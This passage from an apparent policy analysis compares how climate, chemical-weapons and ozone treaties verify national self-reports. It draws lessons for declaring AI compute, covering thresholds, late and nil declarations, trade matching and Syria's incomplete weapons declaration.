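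The UNFCCC's *Problems, constraints, lessons learned and capacity-building needs in preparing national communications* (2026) counts the problems reported by 157 developing countries. All but eight reported at least one difficulty with their inventories. Of these difficulties, 45% concerned data, 38% methods and tools, and 16% institutions. The lack of a legal mandate to prepare reports accounted for only 3%, and confidential data for 1%.

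Those last two numbers probably understate the legal problem. The document counts how often countries mention an issue, not how much damage it does, and one missing law can cause a dozen gaps in the data. An official who has never had the power to demand figures from a company may record the result as "data not available".

### What support achieved

Donors have long paid for help with climate reporting. *Terminal Review of the UNDP-UNEP-GEF Project Global Support Programme* (Prasada Rao, 2022) assesses one of the broadest programmes, which two UN agencies ran from 2015 to 2021 with a budget of $8.95 million. The programme offered training, advice and regional networks to every developing country. Participants consistently called the help useful, and the review rates the programme's effectiveness as satisfactory.

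The programme aimed for better reports, submitted on time and used more at home, and the review finds that it only partly achieved this. Countries still depended on outside money, and staff turnover meant that the training would have to be repeated. The review also finds the programme's own monitoring of outcomes insufficient, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement was due to the programme.

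The budget was small for the job. Spread over some 150 countries and six years, it comes to about $10,000 per country per year, roughly a third of the price of one H100. That would pay for workshops and advice, but not for a permanent statistician with a legal right to see company records. Countries also received separate grants for writing the reports.

### When independent estimates disagree

Scientists can check some official inventories against measurements, and the two sometimes differ widely. Dishonesty is only one of several causes of these gaps.

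The Washington Post investigation compared the reports of 196 countries with independent estimates and found that the official figures left out 8.5 to 13.3 billion tonnes of emissions a year. At least 59% of the gap came from land use. Malaysia, for example, reported that its forests absorbed carbon equal to 73% of its emissions, and subtracted that amount from its total. But much of the disagreement over land comes from differing definitions. *Reconciling global-model estimates and country reporting of anthropogenic forest CO2 sinks* (Grassi et al., 2018) examines a gap of about 4 billion tonnes a year between global models and national reports. It attributes most of the gap to different definitions of which forests people manage and which part of their growth is due to people.

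A second cause is a flawed method, which gives the wrong answer even when everyone follows it correctly. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) used measurements at American wells and pipelines to estimate that 13 million tonnes of methane leaked in 2015, about 60% more than in the official inventory. The official method probably missed leaks from malfunctioning equipment. The United States had plenty of skilled staff, but the error was still far larger than most that Kyoto reviewers found.

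Old data can do similar damage in a country with a large bureaucracy. In 2015 the New York Times reported that China had raised its figure for 2012 coal use by about 600 million tonnes, or 17%, after an economic census. The earlier figure had left out much of the coal burned by small companies.

Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing national greenhouse gas budgets reported in UNFCCC inventories against atmospheric inversions*, estimated emissions from the concentration of gases in the air. Their estimates of methane from fossil fuels were well above the official figures for several oil and gas producers in Central Asia and the Persian Gulf. These governments could have reasons to understate leaks from a major export industry, but they could also have used a standard leak rate that doesn't fit their pipelines. Atmospheric measurements can't show whether a government knew its figure was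 too low.

To tell honest gaps from deliberate misreporting, a reviewer has to look at how the government produced its figure. Honest gaps usually leave traces, such as an entry marked "not estimated" or an old survey. They also produce errors in both directions, so a country whose mistakes always favour it deserves a closer look. The best evidence may be how a government responds when better data become available. China, for example, published its higher coal figure. If a government receives good company records but keeps reporting the old number, a lack of data no longer explains its figure.

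Letting states claim flexibility for themselves makes this test harder to apply. A government that wants to hide a source of emissions can cite a lack of data, and reviewers are not allowed to ask whether the claim is true.

### Do poor states have compute to count?

Weak reporting capacity may matter little for AI, because the states with the weakest statistics have hardly any AI chips. The available counts largely support this. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, University of Oxford, 2025) recorded where the leading cloud companies offer AI chips for rent. It found such sites in just over 30 countries, and American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of them. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the combined performance of the large AI machines they could identify, and China had 15%, leaving about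 10% for all other countries.

Neither count is complete. The Oxford study lists locations rather than chips, and leaves out machines that companies or governments keep for their own use. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's total. But enough uncounted machines to change the findings would need a great deal of electricity, which many of the poorest countries don't have.

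Most poor states could easily write a compute declaration, since they would either declare that they have no compute or list a university cluster. Even a country with three commercial data centres would need only three chip counts from three owners. The gaps in old activity data that take up much of the UNFCCC's documents would mostly disappear.

Compute poses a difficulty because it arrives in very large amounts at once. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a data centre at Olkaria in Kenya, starting at 100 megawatts and expandable to a gigawatt. At the power use implied by Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, the first stage could run about 90,000 H100-equivalents and the full site about 900,000. Announced plans often shrink or stall. But completing just the first stage of one such project can take a country from almost no compute to just under a boundary of 100,000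 H100-equivalents, a more sudden change than ever occurs in a country's emissions.

Under Paris-style deadlines, such a step could go unreported for years. The flexible rule allows a report filed in December 2026 to end with data for 2023, so a data centre that opened in January 2024 would not have to appear until the report due in December 2028, almost five years later. If the host were one of the least developed countries, it would not have to file even that report.

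Suppose a foreign cloud company opens a 100-megawatt site in a country with no office for AI and no law that lets officials inspect servers. The company tells the government that the site holds 85,000 H100-equivalents. The government has no reason to doubt the number and reports it, which keeps the country in the lower tier.

Officials could check the company's claim against two sets of records they already have. The national grid operator knows how much power the site draws. At the rate used for Olkaria, 100 megawatts would support about 90,000 H100-equivalents, which fits the claim. But newer chips do more work per watt, and if the site's chips needed a third less power for the same work, the same supply would support about 134,000. Officials could also use customs records, since every chip in the building came through a port. This resembles Kyoto's check of fuel use against imports. But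 customs codes generally put AI servers in the same category as other computers, so the records would show the value and weight of the shipments but not the number of chips.

Trained inspectors would settle the question in days, for much less than the cost of building a national statistical system. Support for a compute treaty could therefore consist largely of lending inspectors to governments that want them and have a law that lets them in. The treaty could allow a poor state more time and less detailed forms without letting it exempt itself from declaring a large site. Under the Paris rule, the government could cite its lack of auditors as a constraint, and nobody could question the figure. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would then have a reason to build there.

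The company's home state is usually better able to check. It has the auditors, and it can require the company to report chips held abroad. As with training runs, reviewers could compare the home state's declaration with the host's, although both figures would come from the same company unless one of the governments had checked independently. For most of the cloud sites in the Oxford study, the home state would be the United States or China, so this check would fail over much of the world if either stayed out of the treaty or left it.

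## The Chemical Weapons Convention: routine errors and deliberate omissions

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, routinely compares two governments' reports of the same shipment, much as the body overseeing a compute treaty might compare a host state's account of a data centre with one from the owner's home state. The OPCW collects declarations and sends out inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has 193 members and bans chemical weapons completely. The convention also covers ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of weapons are used to make plastics, inks and pesticides. The OPCW's records contain many small mistakes by governments with no apparent wish to deceive. They also document the long investigation of Syria, which left much of a weapons programme out of its declaration.

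### Two thresholds for one plant

The convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics. The convention also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic (carbon-based) chemicals, since some of their equipment might also be suitable for making weapons.

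Companies report to a national authority, which sends the OPCW a declaration for the whole country. Each plant's obligations depend on the quantity of chemicals it handles in a year.

| Chemicals | Annual amount that makes a plant declarable | Annual amount that opens it to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams, for research and medical laboratories | The same |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times as much |
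| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

If a site uses 800 kg a year of a Schedule 2 chemical with a 1-tonne declaration threshold, the government does not have to declare it. At 6 tonnes the government must declare the site, but inspectors make no routine visits. At 12 tonnes the site must let them in. These obligations change automatically as the amount rises. Legally, the thresholds apply to the amount the site actually used, but the OPCW plans its visits from the declarations, so in practice the reported figure determines the site's obligations.

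The Schedule 2 rule counts the highest amount in any of the previous three years, or the amount expected in the next one. A site that used 12 tonnes in 2023 and 6 tonnes in each of the following two years was therefore still open to inspection in 2026. Under a similar rule for compute, a state with 104,000 H100-equivalents could not leave the upper tier by switching off 5,000 of them for a year.

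Governments must declare planned activities as well as past ones. Forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 sites are due by about November 1 of the year before. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reports that 35 of the 37 states that expected to have something to declare in 2026 filed their forecasts on time. The other two, Belgium and Türkiye, were less than a week late.

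A compute treaty could use forecasts to reduce the delay that made Kyoto's reviewed figures so old. If a government knows that a data centre with 30,000 H100-equivalents will open in June, it could declare it the previous autumn, and its new duties could start on the day the chips are switched on. Construction schedules slip, so the government would have to correct the forecast later, but a forecast that is wrong by three months is still more useful than an exact figure from two years ago.

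### What inspectors found in 2024

In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) counts 5,502 declarable facilities in 80 countries, of which 5,072 were open to inspection. It carried out 200 industrial inspections that year.

| Chemicals | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspections | Share of sites open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
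| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% |

The second threshold matters most for Schedule 2, where half of the declared sites are too small for inspection. Most other sites can expect few visits. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would visit a plant in the largest group about once in 32 years. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year. The number fell to about 80 in 2020 and 2021 and has not fully recovered.

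The convention itself favours countries with large industries. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals together, it limits inspections in one country to three plus 5% of the declared sites, up to a maximum of 20 a year. A country with 40 sites can therefore have up to five inspections, or one for every eight sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can have 20, or one for every 50. A similar cap in a compute treaty would mean the least scrutiny per site for the states with the most data centres.

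The 200 inspections took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 each. Those at Schedule 2 sites took 18 each. If a compute treaty had 300 declared data centres and inspected each once a year with the same effort as a Schedule 2 site, it would need 5,400 inspector-days a year, more than twice what the OPCW uses for the entire chemical industry.

None of the inspections ended with an "uncertainty", the OPCW's formal term for a doubt about compliance that it must take up with the government. Eleven left other issues that needed attention. In 108 cases, more than half, inspectors recommended that the government add information to its declaration. Three times, they arrived at a plant and found that it was not subject to inspection, because the declaration was wrong. Inspectors took samples at only six inspections, so the finding of no uncertainties depends mainly on documents, interviews and what they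 could see of the equipment.

All three mistaken visits were to plants in the large group of other organic chemicals, which had 137 inspections. If the same share of all 4,441 plants in that group were misclassified, the total would be about 100, although three cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

All three errors had placed a plant in too strict a class. Routine inspections would tend to find this kind of error even if the opposite kind were more common, because inspectors visit only plants whose declared amounts are above the second threshold. A site that declared 8 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical but used 14 would never be on their list. A tiered compute treaty could miss fewer such sites by adding a few random inspections in the lower tier, especially in states that report figures just below the boundary.

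### Late reports and silence

Declarations of past activities are due 90 days after the end of the year, compared with 15 months under Kyoto. In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that submitted these declarations did so on time, according to the annual report. The report doesn't say whether these totals include nil declarations, which more recent documents count separately.

| Activities in | Filed on time, with something to declare | Filed on time, nil | Filed by March 31, 2026, with something to declare | Filed by March 31, 2026, nil |
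|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 69 | 7 | 90 | 11 |
| 2025 | 66 | 6 | 66 | 6 |

The two rows can't yet be fully compared, because the deadline for 2025 activities was March 31, 2026 itself. For 2024, 77% of the states with something to declare filed on time, and another ten filed within 30 days of the deadline. By the end of April 2025, the OPCW had at least partial declarations from 79 of the 90 states. This is good evidence that governments can report within a few months when companies already have the figures.

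Some wealthy, open governments also filed late. Belgium missed the 2025 deadline by one day, Ireland by two and Denmark by 16. Kuwait's declaration for 2024 arrived on March 30, 2026, almost a year late. Iran and the United Arab Emirates filed on time in 2025 but were missing from the list of on-time declarations in 2026. The OPCW had withdrawn its staff from Syria in March 2026 because of the security situation in the region.

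States with nothing to declare may submit a nil declaration but don't have to, according to a footnote in the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). By March 2026, 92 of the convention's 193 members had sent nothing about their activities in 2024. Most of them probably have no relevant industry, but the convention gives the OPCW no simple way to tell such a country from one that has failed to report.

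The OPCW can at least notice when a government stops reporting. In 2025 it asked eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but sent nothing for 2024 whether they still had anything to declare. At least seven states with activities to declare for 2024, including Serbia, Indonesia and Kuwait, had not declared them by the end of May. Those seven did so later, and Luxembourg filed a nil declaration. The OPCW did not name the eight states it contacted, so these may or may not be the same ones.

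Some governments may not know whether they have anything to declare. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 27 members had either passed no law to carry out the convention or not told the OPCW of one. Only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's request for an update. Without such a law, officials may have no power to make a company reveal what it produces, and the government could truthfully report that it knew of nothing to declare.

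The same document shows how easily governments make mistakes when reporting on themselves. In 2025, some states reported having fewer of the required legal measures than they had claimed in earlier years. The OPCW asked them to check, and some corrected their answers. It attributes part of the problem to poor record-keeping, and a few states also mentioned staff turnover. If a ministry can lose track of laws, which are public and rarely change, it can certainly miscount chips that companies buy, move and replace every few months.

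A compute treaty should require a nil declaration from every member that has nothing to report. Filing one would take very little work, and failing to file would be a breach that the treaty body could act on. The rule would avoid the doubt that optional reporting created under the Paris Agreement. A nil declaration could still be false, but a named official would have had to sign it.

### Two reports of one shipment

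The OPCW checks governments' trade figures against each other. For each Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, a country reports how much it exported to and imported from every other country during the year. If Country A reports sending 120 tonnes of a chemical to Country B, B should report receiving 120 tonnes from A.

The two reports usually disagree. Declarations for 2023 included 1,613 transfers of these chemicals between members, of which 807 were above the threshold for declaration. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of those 807 transfers (70%), involving 89 countries. Its annual report does not give the size or causes of the discrepancies.

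Ordinary trade could produce many of them:

- A ship leaves A in December with 40 tonnes on board and reaches B in January, so the two governments report the cargo in different years.
- The chemical passes through a port in a third country. A reports the port as the destination, while B reports A as the origin.
- One exporter in A sells 60 tonnes, an amount that A's rules require it to report. Twelve small firms in B buy 5 tonnes each, and B's rules don't require firms of that size to report.
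- A reports the weight of a diluted mixture and B the weight of the pure chemical in it.

The rate is also too high for deception to be a likely explanation in most cases. Officials in dozens of countries would have to be falsifying records of legal trade in common industrial chemicals, for no obvious gain. Matching cannot, however, detect a shipment that neither government reports, because the two records still agree.

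Declarations of Schedule 1 chemical transfers match much more often. Members declared 29 transfers for 2023. Both governments reported 28 of them, and only the receiving state reported the other. The amounts are tiny, the shipments are few, and both governments have to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each one. Matching therefore seems to work much better when officials record individual shipments as they happen than when they add up a year's trade afterwards.

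Governments could report transfers of AI chips either in advance or as annual totals. Unlike solvent in a tank, each chip is a separate object with a serial number, and very few companies make advanced chips, so governments could notify the treaty body of every large shipment in advance, as they do for Schedule 1 chemicals. If they reported only annual totals, the figures would probably have the same problems as those for the chemical trade, because servers also pass through trading hubs, and some leave one country in December and reach another in January.

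Suppose a state declares 97,000 H100-equivalents, while its suppliers' export reports add up to 104,000. If most declarations disagreed with the matching export reports, this gap would justify questions but would be poor evidence that the state belonged in the upper tier. A rule that reclassified states on a mismatch alone would change the tier of many states because of clerical errors.

### Syria's declaration

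Members must also declare any chemical weapons they have. Eight countries have declared stockpiles, and by July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything on their lists. One of the eight asked the OPCW not to name it, so public reports call it only "a State Party". This is a useful precedent for governments that would be willing to declare military computing to inspectors but not publicly.

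Syria joined the convention in September 2013. According to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), it did so under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country in 2014 for destruction abroad. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, including one it had at first left out. The dispute has been about whether Syria's declaration was complete.

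In 2014, a Declaration Assessment Team from the OPCW began to examine Syria's declaration. It recorded each gap or contradiction as an "outstanding issue", which stayed open until Syria supplied enough information to resolve it. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

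Under questioning, Bashar al-Assad's government amended its declaration 20 times. It added a production facility, four research and development sites, activities involving six chemical warfare agents, and many munitions. Corrections on this scale are hard to explain as clerical errors, because a government would not ordinarily overlook a weapons factory. The OPCW's Director-General repeatedly told member states that the declaration "still cannot be considered accurate and complete".

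At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, Russia's representative argued that the OPCW's staff had politicised the issue and artificially dragged out the inquiry for more than ten years (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026, automatic transcript). A reviewer who can always ask another question can indeed keep a state under suspicion indefinitely. But the Assad government's own amendments had already confirmed that its first declaration was seriously incomplete, and inspectors found more undeclared weapons after the government fell.

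### A gap without a number

The reviewers could show that the declaration was wrong but not what a correct one would contain. For example, one unresolved issue concerns a Schedule 2 chemical that inspectors detected in November 2018 at Barzah, a research site near Damascus. Syria did not adequately explain its presence, and when inspectors asked again on a visit in November 2024, they got no new technical information. A trace of a chemical is evidence that somebody had it there, but inspectors cannot tell from it how much was made, when it was made or where the rest went.

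Kyoto's reviewers could fill a gap with a calculated estimate. No formula exists for estimating the size of a secret weapons programme, because how many weapons a government makes depends on its decisions and not on the size of its population or economy.

A hidden data centre would fall between these cases. Suppose a state declares 60,000 H100-equivalents, and reviewers then learn from a former employee that it has another site. The declaration is false, but the true total might be 70,000 or 170,000. If the boundary between tiers is 100,000, reviewers can't place the state in either one under a rule that requires a total. Electricity or sales records might narrow the range, if the government let reviewers see them.

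The convention allowed the OPCW's members to act before the organization had quantified Syria's missing weapons, but they acted slowly, and only by political decision. In July 2020 the Executive Council, a body of 41 states, gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve every outstanding issue with its declaration. Syria completed none of these steps.

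In April 2021, seven and a half years after the convention took effect for Syria, the conference of all members voted 87 to 15 to suspend several of Syria's rights, including its right to vote. According to Newsday, no member state had received such a penalty before. The incomplete declaration was only part of the reason. Investigators had also concluded that Syria's air force carried out the 2017 attacks, so a false declaration alone would probably not have led to the same penalty.

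The suspension reduced Syria's influence within the OPCW but did not change its obligations or give inspectors any new access. Syria still did not submit a complete declaration, and when Assad fled the country on December 8, 2024, his government had not taken the steps the Council had demanded.

### After the government fell

The new authorities let inspectors in, and OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025. The OPCW Executive Council decision *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) contrasts this with "more than 11 years of obstruction" under the old government.

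Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report from May, puts the number of further locations that may have been involved at more than 100. By then, OPCW teams had visited more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples, interviewed former weapons experts and received 37 boxes of documents. At least four of the sites they visited could be declarable under the convention.

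In early May 2026, a team visited several high-priority undeclared locations and found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets. They included rockets similar to those used in a sarin attack that killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). In June, Syria amended its declaration again. It added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and the two sites where it was storing the newly found material, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported from a United Nations briefing. In August, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs.

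Syria's declaration was still incomplete. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November a team identified what it believed to be more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. The OPCW (2026) has begun reassessing the whole programme, with an inventory of all its sites, equipment and munitions, instead of continuing to correct the old list.

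The new government is cooperating, but it can't simply hand over the true figures, because it did not run the programme. It also lacks equipment and trained people. After an OPCW team visited sites near Aleppo in January 2026, the Syrian army began investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a location that Syria had reported to the OPCW. Two months later, security threats forced the OPCW to suspend its work in the country for several weeks. So a state can give inspectors full access and still be unable to produce an accurate declaration for years.

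The work is also expensive. By May 2026, governments had given or promised €64.3 million for the Syrian missions, in addition to more than €48 million for destroying chemicals in 2013 and 2014.

Libya had a similar experience on a smaller scale. It declared its chemical weapons in 2004, and after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011 its new government declared mustard gas and artillery shells that the old one had left out. In both countries, the largest corrections became possible only after a revolution or civil war removed the government that wrote the declaration, and no treaty can rely on that happening.

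Syria regained its rights on July 9, 2026, although it had not met the original conditions. Under the 2021 decision, the suspension would end once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed the three steps, but in May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none. In November 2025, however, the conference had authorised the Executive Council to restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", adding that this would set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus. According to DW, 67 states sponsored the decision, and the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances".

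This was probably the right decision, because keeping the suspension would have punished a government that was helping inspectors for the conduct of an earlier one that had blocked them. But it is awkward for anyone who wants automatic rules, because the members had written a precise condition in advance and replaced it with a vote when it gave a result that almost nobody wanted.

### Challenge inspections

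The convention provides challenge inspections for sites that a government has not declared. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Inspectors can arrive with as little as 12 hours' notice. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request.

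The power to request a challenge inspection is stronger on paper than anything in the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement, but no member appears to have used it since 1997. The OPCW received no request in 2024, although it continues to train its inspectors for one. Even Syria was inspected under special decisions by the Executive Council and the UN Security Council, not through a challenge inspection.

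The likely reasons are political. A government that asks for a challenge inspection has to accuse another state openly, and may reveal what its intelligence services know. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the suspect looks innocent. The accused state can also demand an inspection in return. Each government may therefore prefer to wait for another to make the request.

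These reasons would apply at least as strongly to AI. The states best able to detect a hidden data centre would probably be the United States and China, and each would worry about exposing its sources and prompting inspections of its own companies. The OPCW's experience suggests that inspectors would rarely visit undeclared sites if a compute treaty allowed such visits only after an accusation by another member.

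## The Montreal Protocol: a country's class set by its reported consumption

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the closest precedent for a treaty that sorts states into tiers by a number. Developing countries got lighter duties if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year, and they reported that consumption themselves. Scientists could also check the reports against measurements of the chemicals in the atmosphere, whereas the chemical weapons inspectors in Syria never had a check of this kind.

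### How the treaty counts

The first targets were CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and insulating foam, and halons, which they used in fire extinguishers. Governments don't have to find out who uses the chemicals, because the treaty defines consumption by what factories make and what crosses the border:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Each chemical has a weight based on how much damage it does. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as one tonne, and a tonne of the most harmful halon counts as ten. Suppose a country of 4 million people makes and exports none of these chemicals, and imports 800 tonnes of CFC-11 and 20 tonnes of that halon in a year. Its weighted consumption is 800 + 20 × 10, or 1,000 tonnes, which is 0.25 kilograms per person. If a clerk types 40 tonnes of halon instead of 20, the figure rises to 0.30 kilograms and the country no longer qualifies. The factors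 that convert AI chips into H100-equivalents could magnify a typing error in the same way.

A per-capita limit would suit compute badly, because the danger from a training run doesn't depend on the country's population. If the limit were one H100-equivalent per thousand people, a country of 2 million people with 3,000 H100-equivalents would be in the upper tier, while a country of a billion with 900,000 would be in the lower one.

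### What the lighter class was worth

The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, sets out the conditions in *Article 5*. A developing country could delay the main restrictions by ten years if its consumption was below 0.3 kilograms per person when the treaty took effect for it, or at any later time until January 1, 1999. The delay applied to a timetable from 1990, which governments later tightened for industrialised countries, so those countries had to give up CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

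The class also determined who paid. Countries outside it contributed to the Multilateral Fund, and countries inside could draw on the fund to replace their equipment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues Relating to the Reclassification of Developing Country Parties* (1993) gives the sums involved. Nine developing countries were then outside the class, and together they owed 2.6% of the fund's contributions. If all nine joined the class and asked for help, ending their consumption would cost the fund about $450 million, and closing South Korea's production plants would cost another $186 million. South Korea owed the fund about $919,000 for 1993.

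"Developing country" had no numerical definition. Governments drew up a list of 130 countries in 1989 and added Turkey in 1991. In 1992 they decided to judge later applications case by case, without adopting criteria, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/7*. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on definitions and classification* lists applications from South Africa and several former Soviet republics, as well as requests to leave from Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia, all of which joined the European Union. The 0.3-kilogram test therefore applied only to states that governments had already classed as developing by political decision.

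### Why entry closed in 1999

In 1993 the Ozone Secretariat pointed out that the rule had a circular effect. Developing countries above the limit had to give up CFCs by 1996. As they did so, their consumption would fall below 0.3 kilograms and they would qualify for the lighter class, with its delay and funding. The secretariat wrote to the nine countries to ask whether they would use the delay if this happened.

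The 1999 cut-off at least stopped countries from entering this way after that date. A compute treaty could create the same circular problem. If the upper tier required a state to shut down chips, complying might bring the state below the boundary, and it would then be free to switch them on again. Chemical weapons inspectors avoid a similar problem at some sites by using the highest annual amount from the last three years.

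A fixed class has a drawback too. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were outside the lighter class in 1993 but in it by March 2014, according to a list reproduced by FindLaw (2025), a legal website. Governments have since extended the treaty to HFCs, which replaced CFCs and warm the climate. Countries in the lighter class don't have to make their final cut in HFCs until 2045 or 2047, so a test of CFC use in the 1990s will still affect their obligations on different chemicals half a century later.

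### Crossing the limit in either direction

Article 5 forbids countries in the lighter class to exceed 0.3 kilograms, but a country that did so would not automatically change class. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/15*, adopted in 1992, other governments would consider each case "when requested to do so by the developing country". The Implementation Committee, ten governments that deal with breaches, could then seek an amicable solution, such as a schedule for cutting consumption or money to help make the cuts. A government that had reported 0.35 kilograms therefore had little reason to request that its case be considered.

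Countries had more reason to report a move into the lighter class than out of it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/4* records that in November 1993 the annual conference kept Cyprus, Kuwait, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates outside that class because they consumed more than 0.3 kilograms per person. The conference moved Malta and Bahrain into the class, backdated to 1991, because their own data put them below the limit.

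The figures behind these decisions were less certain than the limit. Two months earlier, the secretariat had listed Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that had sent no data, so it had to classify them from other information. Bahrain's first report, in 1990, had put it above the limit. In February 1993, Bahrain corrected that report and added a figure for 1991, which qualified it.

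Jordan had gone further in 1991. It protested that its earlier data were wrong, got time to correct them, and entered the class on the revised figures. The Ozone Secretariat disliked the precedent and proposed that no country should gain financially from correcting its data, and that Jordan should perhaps be the last exception.

### Countries without complete data

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5* records the rules the conference adopted for these cases in 1994. If a developing country had not sent complete data, the secretariat could place it in either class temporarily, using the information available. A country could stay in the lighter class on this basis for two years, and for up to two more only if it had asked the treaty's committees for help with its data. It would lose the status earlier if it still had not reported its base-year consumption a year after the fund approved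 its national plan and support for its ozone office.

Governments could correct their figures, but they had to explain the change, and a correction could not alter their class for that year. If a country reported 0.32 kilograms for 1994 and later corrected this to 0.28, it stayed outside the class for 1994, though a low figure for 1995 could still bring it in. The fund would finish any project it had approved while a country's status was temporary, even if complete data later moved the country out of the class.

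The two-year limit seems to have worked more as pressure than as a deadline. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/17*, from 2003, Cambodia, Nauru, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Suriname had finally reported, so their status was no longer temporary. Cape Verde, Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia had received help with data collection but had still reported nothing. The conference declared these four in breach of their reporting duties and urged them to send data quickly, but did not remove them from the class. Many of the countries concerned had joined the treaty only recently, which may explain the conference's patience. At least three of the four were on the 2014 list.

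### Was reclassification automatic?

*The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) follows the Implementation Committee's work up to the end of 1995. That year, the figures for five developing countries put them above the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, and a strict rule would have given all five the heavier duties. Kuwait then found a typographical error in its halon data. Lebanon objected to the United Nations estimate of its population and offered one from the World Bank, and the committee advised that the country's own number had to be used. Both countries fell back below the limit.

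Cyprus and Slovenia accepted the heavier duties because they hoped to join the European Union, none of whose members counted as developing countries. The United Arab Emirates had not even sent its base-year data.

Kuwait's and Lebanon's claims may well have been correct, but nobody tested them in any depth. Victor found that the committee never checked whether any country's data were true, although it had the authority to do so. The secretariat asked governments privately about figures that looked unreasonable, but its reports to the committee dealt only with missing data. Some committee members argued for the rules on corrections because they suspected that governments had manipulated data to stay below the limit.

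The committee was better at getting countries to report at all. In 1993 it invited nine governments to explain why they had sent no base-year data, and five supplied the data at the meeting or shortly before it. Mauritania still had not reported in 1995, when the committee recommended removing it from the class with lighter obligations. It sent the data within days, before the conference could vote.

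The arithmetic was automatic, but the committee could only recommend a classification, and the conference made the final decision. In the years Victor studied, the conference never departed far from the committee's advice, so political votes were a smaller weakness than the figures. A country close to the limit could dispute a halon entry or a population estimate, and its own figure was usually accepted.

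### Reporting today

In 1995, about half of the treaty's members had not sent their annual data for 1993. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) shows that all 198 members have now reported for every year up to 2023, and all but Armenia for 2024. Of the 197 reports for 2024, 170 met the deadline, nine months after the end of the year. By August 28, 2026, a month before the next deadline, 136 members had reported for 2025. The 2025 edition counted 112 at the same stage.

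This is a much better record than that of the Paris Agreement or the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it includes very poor countries. Money probably explains much of it. Victor concluded that grants for gathering data had done more to improve developing countries' reporting than the committee's questions had.

The Montreal Protocol requires a government with nothing to report to write zero, while the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves such nil declarations optional. Eight members left boxes blank in their forms for 2024, and all eight later either confirmed that they meant zero or sent new forms. The secretariat also tells importing countries what exporters have reported sending them. In May 2026 it sent these totals to 161 governments, which could then look for shipments missing from their own records.

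Corrections remain common when a country exceeds a limit. Four countries first reported HFC consumption above their limits for 2024 and then revised it (the figures are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent):

| Country | Limit | First report | Corrected report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eritrea | 169,249 | 169,266 | 169,245 |
| Mozambique | 655,255 | 1,184,182 | 652,110 |
| Namibia | 774,924 | 916,622 | 600,368 |
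| Uganda | 39,432 | 94,318 | 35,728 |

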